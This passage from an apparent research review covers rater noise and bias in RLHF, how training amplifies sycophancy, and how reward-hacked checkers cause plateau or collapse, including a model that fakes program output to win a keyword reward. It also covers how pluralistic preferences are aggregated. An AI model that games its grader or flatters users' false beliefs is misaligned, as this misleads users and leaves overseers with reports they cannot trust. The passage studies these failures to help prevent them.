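$$0.8 \cdot P(\text{more than } k/2 \text{ errors at } 0.2) + 0.2 \cdot P(\text{more than } k/2 \text{ errors at } 0.7)$$

For nine raters, this is 0.8 × 0.0196 + 0.2 × 0.9012, or 19.6%. The two kinds of comparison move in opposite directions as the panel grows:

| Raters | Wrong on ordinary comparisons | Wrong on misleading comparisons | Wrong overall |
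|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 78.4% | 24.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 90.1% | 19.6% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 95.0% | 19.3% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 98.3% | 19.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 20.0% |

Going from 15 raters to 25 removes about 0.3 percentage points of error on ordinary comparisons and adds about 0.65 on misleading ones. Under Kish's formula for correlated errors, extra raters at worst add nothing, but here they make the verdict slightly less accurate.

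Majority voting can widen a reward model's scoring errors by more than the overall error rate suggests. If 70% of individual labels favour the worse response, the Bradley–Terry formula scores that response ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher. If the developer instead trains on the majority verdicts of 25 raters, 98.3% of the labels favour the worse response and the gap grows to about 4 points. Training on the share of votes would keep the gap at 0.85, but the model would still score the worse response higher.

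How much this matters depends on whether the misleading comparisons have anything in common. If raters choose the worse response for a different reason each time, the reward model has no general rule to learn from their mistakes. If the worse response they choose is usually the longer one, the reward model can learn to reward length, and it will then do so even for responses that no rater has seen.

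### Known biases of human raters

Length is the most familiar example, but raters' preference for it can be weak. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were on average only about three words longer than rejected ones. Formatting can have a larger effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train reward models. A response won 65.5% of the time when it was the only one with a list, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one with jargon. These preferences aren't necessarily errors, since a list may make an answer easier to read.

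There is less evidence on confident tone. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government service that collects comparisons between chatbots. The paper warns that longer or more confident responses may win even when their information is no better, but it presents this only as a potential bias.

For agreement with the user, there are detailed measurements. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, analysed three sets of human choices. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from users of a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. A language model rated how far each response agreed with the user's claims, and the researchers compared the chosen responses with the rejected ones:

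| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Equal | Chosen response agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this is appropriate, because users are often right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters on average still favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment they opposed it by 2.3 points.

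A reward model can also acquire a bias that its raters do not have. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, their choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated features (−0.12), while a strong reward model's correlated positively (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

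These results are compatible with the 54.4% win rate for jargon in ordinary data. Technical language may accompany expertise in that data, so a reward model can learn to favour jargon when people were choosing expertise. More labels of the same kind would reinforce the association, whereas pairs that differ only in jargon would break it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on such pairs, the average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

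### How training enlarges a small bias

A weak preference in the labels can become a common behaviour in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, the ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one.

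Suppose that endorsing a false belief earns Δ points more than correcting it and that responses do not otherwise differ in reward. If p is the share of responses that endorse the belief, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If raters choose the endorsement 59% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a Δ of ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36. A model that originally endorses the belief in 20% of its responses will do so in 26% with β = 1 and in 90% with β = 0.1. More ratings would make the estimate of Δ more precise, but they would not reduce Δ.

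Real reward models often score corrections higher on average. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On the rest, the same formula predicts that weak optimisation will make the language model less sycophantic. Strong optimisation can still make it more sycophantic if a few endorsing responses have extremely high scores.

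Training can also raise the grader's error rate. Suppose a language model initially gives 20% correct responses, all of which the grader approves, 4% wrong ones that it approves because of some recognisable feature, and 76% wrong ones that it rejects. The grader then approves 4 in 80 wrong responses, or 5%. Under the formula, training multiplies the shares of correct and wrongly approved responses by the same factor, so their ratio stays at five to one. Once the rejected responses have disappeared, 83% of responses are correct and the grader approves everything. The discrimination index J has fallen from 0.95 to 0, and further training has no signal. Random errors cannot raise the grader's error rate in this way, because they give the language model no feature to learn.

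### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors in controlled experiments with an automatic checker, not human raters. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% with a correct checker. They then altered the checker in several ways:

| What the checker did wrong | Result |
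|---|---|
| Made random errors | Usually slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Approved wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Approved any response with a certain keyword | Plateau or collapse, depending on the keyword |

Wrong rejections did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved, although later than usual. Wrong approvals did more harm. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, it was approving nearly every wrong answer by about the fiftieth update, and learning stalled.

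In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), the effect of rewarding a keyword depended on the behaviour that came with it. One keyword usually appeared alongside ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and rewarding it led to a plateau, with a final accuracy of 64.3%. Rewarding another led the model to imitate the output of a computer program and make up the result, and final accuracy was 0.6%. With the correct checker, it was 85.6%.

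Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the "conditional advantage" of a pattern. They score all responses with the correct checker, calculate each one's advantage over the others in its group, and average the advantages of those that contain the pattern. A negative average means the pattern accompanies worse answers. Rewarding such a pattern tended to cause collapse if it was common before training, but if it was rare, it usually became rarer and did no harm. Patterns with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau.

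The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one. The researchers then changed it to accept wrong answers on only one side, either too high or too low. The checker now made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for the larger model, probably because one-sided errors push all the answers in the same direction. A rater bias towards longer or more agreeable responses is also one-sided, although the comparison with the arithmetic task is an inference.

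Using the correct checker for some updates helped. One update in ten was enough to make training slow down instead of plateauing, but preventing collapse took one update in two. In most cases, the models kept producing the pattern alongside correct reasoning. With human feedback, the equivalent might be having experts check some of the labels, but these experiments don't show how many they would need to check.

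Gupta and Joshi reached a similar conclusion from a review of 58 studies, nearly all about automatic checkers or model judges. They argue that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In their account, random mistakes tend to slow training, while wrong approvals that the language model can learn to obtain may make it plateau or collapse. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and several central results rest on a single run.

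### Wrong answer keys and leaky tests

Human errors can also do harm when they don't form a simple pattern that a language model can exploit. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries. A model is rewarded if its query returns the same result as the human-written query. Zhu and Kang examined 600 tasks and corrected 372 (62%). They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both versions. Training on the original tasks gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

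These were real human errors, but in an answer key rather than in preference labels. A wrong key is especially harmful because it also makes the checker reject the right answer. J can be negative on such a question, and more attempts then only reinforce the wrong answer.

In mathematics, Zhu and Kang also found that earlier studies had overstated how well models learn from wrong answers. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one dataset were right. After removing these, they trained a model with an answer key made up entirely of wrong answers it had produced itself. Its accuracy on a standard test was 9 points lower than when it was trained with the correct key. It earned more reward during training with the wrong key, because it already tended to make those mistakes.

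Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found no comparable loss from a different natural error. Zhang trained small models to write programs for 250 tasks, using the three or so tests that came with each task to determine the reward. These tests repeatedly approved some wrong programs. A second group of models trained on the same tasks with about 100 different tests per task. After 400 updates in the main experiment, the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the larger test sets, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points for the loss.

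The inflation was only partly an artefact of the stricter tests. An audit of the main experiment found that about 48% of the programs flagged as wrongly approved, counted each time they earned a reward, were actually wrong. Their share did not grow during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. The same kinds of wrong program had appeared before training, and they showed no sign of a deliberate exploit.

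One difference between the two studies is that a weak test usually still rewards a correct program, whereas a wrong answer key usually punishes the correct answer. The mistakes in Zhang's tests also differed from task to task, so a model that passed one weak test learned no trick that worked on the others. A frozen error can therefore do little damage. Human preferences for agreement or attractive formatting are more likely to carry over from one prompt to another, so they are more like the keyword errors of Egashira and colleagues. But raters also care about correctness, so a pleasing style doesn't guarantee approval as the keyword did.

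### Corrections that assume independent errors

If a developer knows how often graders err, the correction that El Mansouri and colleagues use can restore the right average reward, but not the right reward on each comparison. For simplicity, we can assume that the raters who err on 20% of ordinary comparisons and 70% of misleading ones err at the same rates when they approve or reject single responses. Good responses then earn 0.6 points more than bad ones on ordinary prompts and 0.4 points less on misleading ones.

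The correction uses only the overall error rate of 30%, so it divides both differences by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, giving +1.5 and −1.0. Their weighted average is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 1, as intended, but the wrong signal on misleading prompts is now 2.5 times as strong.

Zhu and Kang tested a related method that assumes independent errors. In the mathematics experiments, it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, even though they gave it the true error rate of 50%. On the database questions, it performed 5.1% to 16.3% worse than training on corrected data.

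Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, found a similar failure with preference labels. They reversed labels according to features of the responses, including their length, and compared several variants of DPO. The methods called cDPO and rDPO assume one error rate for all comparisons. The researchers' own method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate probability of reversal for each comparison. For a model with one billion parameters, the share of clean test comparisons ranked correctly was:

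| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

The result supports modelling the cause of an error, but the test favoured FA-DPO. The errors were simulated, and FA-DPO modelled them using length features, which the researchers had also used to help choose which labels to reverse. With real labels, a developer would have to guess which features were relevant. The developer may also be unable to tell from the labels alone whether people were biased towards long answers or sincerely preferred them.

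Removing one known bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter, but they expressed more confidence and answered open factual questions less accurately. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their original levels. The reward model was a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the project that had used careful human checking.

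Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the true rewards of those responses are known. The developer has to examine what the language model writes after training with the corrected reward and track several features at once. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to confirm success.

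### Larger populations and systematic errors

A larger population reduces random error, but it also gives the grader more chances to overrate something. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses have a feature that earns them an undeserved top score. A group of eight contains at least one such response in 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of cases, and a group of 64 does in 47%. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring response will therefore choose an overrated one about six times as often from the larger group.

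Shapira and colleagues studied this with best-of-n selection. They divided questions by whether reward models gave higher average scores to endorsing the user's mistake or to correcting it. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on questions where endorsement scored higher and less common on the others.

The theorems on offspring populations show a similar asymmetry. Extra offspring help when noise only makes strings look worse, but can do harm when it makes bad strings look excellent. Egashira and colleagues likewise found in experiments that wrong approvals did more harm than wrong rejections, although no theorem connects the two settings.

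In GRPO, the effect of group size is less clear because training does not just keep the highest-scoring response. Larger groups make the update follow the average reward more closely, so they can help or harm depending on whether the reward is right. They may also make a rare response that exploits the reward appear earlier in training. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review added eight artificial biases to model judges, and training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 updates. More responses per update might have shortened that delay, but this is an inference. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as an open problem.

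### Changing the error instead of averaging it

The case against more ratings applies when the raters' error rates are fixed, but a developer can change them. In the voting example, suppose better instructions or a search tool reduce the error on misleading comparisons from 70% to 40%, while the error on the other comparisons stays at 20%. Additional raters become useful again because the error on misleading comparisons is now below one half. A single rater is wrong in 24% of cases, a majority of nine in 6.9% and a majority of 25 in 3.1%.

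A more varied pool of raters can have the same effect. If half of the pool errs on 70% of misleading comparisons and the other half on only 20%, a randomly chosen rater errs 45% of the time. A majority of 25 raters is then wrong on 31% of those comparisons, compared with 98% if every rater errs 70% of the time. This works only if the new raters do not share the misconception.

The low preference for agreement in Community Alignment is encouraging, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative groups of annotators may help. But their comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more likely to reward agreement when they judge answers to their own prompts, since they may share the mistake in the question. If so, having independent raters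 judge the answers would reduce the bias without requiring more ratings.

The evidence for giving raters better tools is more direct. In the labelling experiment for Skywork-Reward-V2, raters with such tools produced much better training data than raters without them. Tools are most useful for catching errors of fact, such as a wrong date. They may do less to counter a preference for a pleasant tone. *compar:IA* argues that many such biases reflect general tendencies in human judgement and are hard to remove when collecting data.

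Checking every comparison carefully is expensive, so the developer also needs to know where raters are likely to be wrong. A small audit against a better standard may show this. High agreement does not, because a whole panel can be misled by the same comparison. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrongly approved work that each task later produced. In a comparable audit of preference labels, experts would recheck a few comparisons of each kind, such as those in which the longer or more agreeable response won. The developer could then reserve careful checking for the kinds on which most raters had been wrong.

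## When disagreement is not error

An expert audit can find raters' mistakes only if the comparisons have right answers, just as the theorems on noisy fitness assume that every string has a true fitness. A comparison of two chatbot responses may have no right answer. Raters may want different things from a response or read the request differently, and some may have no preference until somebody asks for one.

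### Different wishes and unclear requests

One comparison in MultiPref is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response discusses style and other factors in 356 words, while the second says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. A rater who wants advice and a rater in a hurry can disagree about which response is better without either making a mistake.

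Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of such disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They selected comparisons in which raters preferred opposite responses and at least one rater had a strong preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of them and assigned causes, sometimes several to one comparison:

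| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than rater error. The clearest cases involve safety and refusals. When a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejected the idea and the other listed methods. Two raters can understand both responses and still disagree about what an assistant should do.

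The figures for length and format are weaker evidence. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses without asking the raters, and their classifications agreed with each other only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Two responses that differ in length may also differ in accuracy without anyone noticing.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice often gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

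Both seem to occur in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

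The second rater may have found the answer balanced on one day and evasive on another. Both readings are reasonable, so the average of the two scores isn't obviously closer to the truth than either score. These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explained each choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these cases, and some praised the response they had rejected.

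The page showed only one response, so participants had to remember the text to notice the swap. The experiment is good evidence that people's explanations don't prove a settled preference. It is weaker evidence that their choices were arbitrary, because some participants who missed the swap still gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen.

### How more ratings change the winner

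If raters want different things, collecting more ratings per comparison can change which response wins. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. All raters are consistent and make no mistakes. A beats B and C in 55% of comparisons with each, and B always beats C.

A developer who trains on majority labels will put A first, because most raters prefer it to each alternative. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that majority labels lead to the Copeland rule, a voting method that ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win.

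A reward model trained on the raw labels, with all pairs sampled equally often, will rank B first. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 72.5%. A averages 55% and C averages 22.5%. The fitted Bradley–Terry score for B is about 0.53 higher than A's, so the model predicts that B would beat A 63% of the time, although 55% of raters prefer A.

Ranking candidates by their average share of wins is equivalent to using the Borda count, a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training follows this rule whenever labels depend on "hidden context", which is anything that influences the rater but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. *Direct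 Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO.

The reason lies in the training loss. At its minimum, raising or lowering any single score brings no improvement, which requires each response's predicted share of wins to equal its actual share:

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_y-r_z))} \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \text{ beats } z)$$

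Here y is the response in question, and z ranges over all responses, including y itself, where the comparison counts as a tie. The left side increases with y's score, so a response with a larger share of wins must have a higher score.

The same theorem can be used to find the panel size at which the winner changes. If nine randomly chosen raters vote on each comparison, the majority prefers A to B in 62.1% of cases, and likewise A to C. The average shares of wins are then:

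| Raters per comparison | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| 9 | 62.1% | 68.9% |
| 17 | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| 19 | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

B leads with panels of up to 17 raters, and A leads with panels of 19 or more. Resampling on OneMax brings the measured fitness closer to the true fitness, but in this example there was no error to remove, and the larger panels only turned a narrow majority into a one-sided label.

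Statistics can't settle which winner is better. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, but report the criticism that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. Majority rule follows the direct vote between A and B, but it gives 45% of people their last choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours, in which the Borda count chooses red although three of the five rank blue first. The paper calls this result counterintuitive.

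Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can also reward dishonest rating. If the 55% who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's share of wins would fall to 45% and A would come first.

The result of pooling raw labels also depends on which responses the language model writes. B leads because it easily beats C. If C made up less than 10% of the responses drawn for comparison, with A and B equally common, A would come first. Halpern and colleagues warn that a language model may write many near-copies of one answer, which can change the scores of the other answers. Drawing more responses from the same model would not remove this effect, because the proportions would stay the same.

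Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of the students have no use for information about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information annoys 80% of students by one point and benefits the other 20% by ten points. A response that includes it is worth 1.2 points more on average than one that leaves it out, but loses 80% of the comparisons between them.

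Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training still ranks responses by their average value if differences between raters act like independent random errors with the same distribution for every response. But they also prove that no method can guarantee this ranking in general from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels.

Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count respects unanimous preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that a model trained with Bradley–Terry can rank one response above another that every rater prefers, if the score has to be a weighted sum of a response's features.

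### Separating inconsistency from stable difference

Some disagreement is still error. A response that gives the wrong year for a treaty is wrong whatever the raters value, and a rater who scores the same greeting both 10 and 100 is being inconsistent. Researchers can separate a person's inconsistency from differences between people by asking several people to judge the same comparisons several times each.

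Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this by asking which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people, who answered questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in each session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

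One of these comparisons split the answers 53% to 47%. Yet on average, a participant's more frequent answer made up 86% of their responses, whereas tossing a coin would give only about 59% over 20 repeats. Most participants therefore had a preference, but they differed in which option they preferred.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each source contributes. The variance of all the answers together is 0.53 × 0.47, or 0.249. For a person who gives their usual answer a share s of the time, the variance is s(1 − s). Participants' values of s had a mean of 0.864 and a standard deviation of 0.144, so the average variance within a person is

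$$0.864 \times 0.136 - 0.144^2 \approx 0.097$$

Individual inconsistency thus accounts for about 39% of the variance, and stable differences between people account for the other 61%. Asking one person many times would reveal that person's view, and asking many people would reveal the 53–47 split, but neither would establish who should get the kidney.

The inconsistency didn't seem to come from carelessness. On this comparison, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

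People can also change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people similar questions over three to five sessions. Answers to repeated comparisons changed 6% to 20% of the time. They then fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session. If a person's answers vary but the fitted model stays much the same, the person is probably applying one rule erratically. If the model changes too, the rule may have changed.

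Of the 404 people, 153 had relatively unstable answers and unstable models, while 55 had unstable answers but stable models. The researchers split the groups at the median, so these numbers do not measure how common each pattern is. Fitted models also vary by chance. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to different sessions of the same person disagreed on about 20% of possible comparisons. Models fitted to simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule still disagreed on 11%, so over half of the apparent change could come from the fitting.

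Even when a person's preference has really changed, it is still unclear which preference a developer should use. Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer details in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or been tired.

Disagreement is harder to separate from error in ratings of chatbot responses. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each participant judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. No two people rated the same comparison, so the study can't show how much they would have disagreed.

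Researchers have also found ways to detect inconsistency without repeating questions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) looks for cycles, in which one rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A rater who chose at random would produce a cycle in only a quarter of triples, so the test needs many triples. *VariErr NLI* (2024) asks annotators to explain their labels and later to judge whether each label and explanation still make sense. A label that its own annotator later rejects is probably an error, and disagreement that remains after this review is more likely to be real.

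*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) instead statistically divides the variation in labels into item difficulty, each annotator's lasting habits, and interactions between annotators. In its case study, habits and interactions contributed more than would be expected if the variation came only from ambiguous items.

A rater can give the same wrong answer every time, for example by misremembering the year of a treaty. Two raters can also pass a consistency test and still disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy in such cases is to clarify the question, not to treat the answers as expressing conflicting values.

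Dropping inconsistent raters can also change whose views count. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is on a 100-point scale. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher scores may come partly from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers did not test whether the filtered labels produce a better reward model.

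### What reward models learn from divided comparisons

A single score can't distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half dislike. When raters are divided over which of two responses is better, the two should ideally at least receive similar scores, but Zhang and colleagues found that they often don't. They trained one model on combined ratings to predict helpfulness scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when raters had strong opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

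Keeping every rater's label did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues used the gap between two answers' scores to predict which comparisons had divided the raters. They measured the probability that a divided comparison ranks as more doubtful than an agreed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On MultiPref, Bradley–Terry models scored 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels. Training a language model on such scores can therefore push it as strongly towards one side of a real dispute as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

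### Keeping the differences

One alternative, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities for a set of possible scores. Suppose half of all people would give one response 4 points and the other half 0, while everybody would give a second response 1.8. The first has the higher average, but a cautious developer who looks at the low end of each distribution would choose the second.

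One test of this used reward models trained on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The training data didn't show which instructions a rater had followed, so the difference was hidden context. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that predicted a distribution of scores did so for 32% when responses were compared by their average scores, but for only 13% when they were compared by the low end of each distribution. With the low-end comparison, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, two percentage points below the standard model's.

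The improvement came from choosing cautiously, not from the distribution alone. Caution is appropriate for harmful requests, but in a dispute over taste it would let a small minority veto a response that most people like. The test also involved two sets of instructions, which are easier to tell apart than individual raters' values.

Zhang and colleagues developed a version that learns from every rater's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. It raised the score for detecting divided comparisons on MultiPref from 0.46 to 0.62, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. Its detection is still far from reliable, and training it requires several labels for each comparison. Extra ratings are useful here for measuring how much people differ, but a few ratings are weak evidence about any single comparison. Three independent raters who each err 18% of the time will split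 two to one on 44% of comparisons that have a right answer. On comparisons that divide the population evenly, three raters will split that way 75% of the time.

Another approach is to model groups separately. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, trains the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In the example with three responses, this would favour B if scores followed the rankings, because no one ranks B last. The developer has to find the groups first, and each group's reward model learns from fewer labels. With ten equal groups, the random error in each group's estimates is about 3.2 times that of an estimate from all the labels.

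A developer can go further and fit a model to each person. Keswani and colleagues found that personal models predicted people's kidney decisions better than a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers, although the models differed in more than their training data. The advantage was smaller for people with unstable preferences. The personal Bradley–Terry models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group, compared with a 5-point difference for the shared model.
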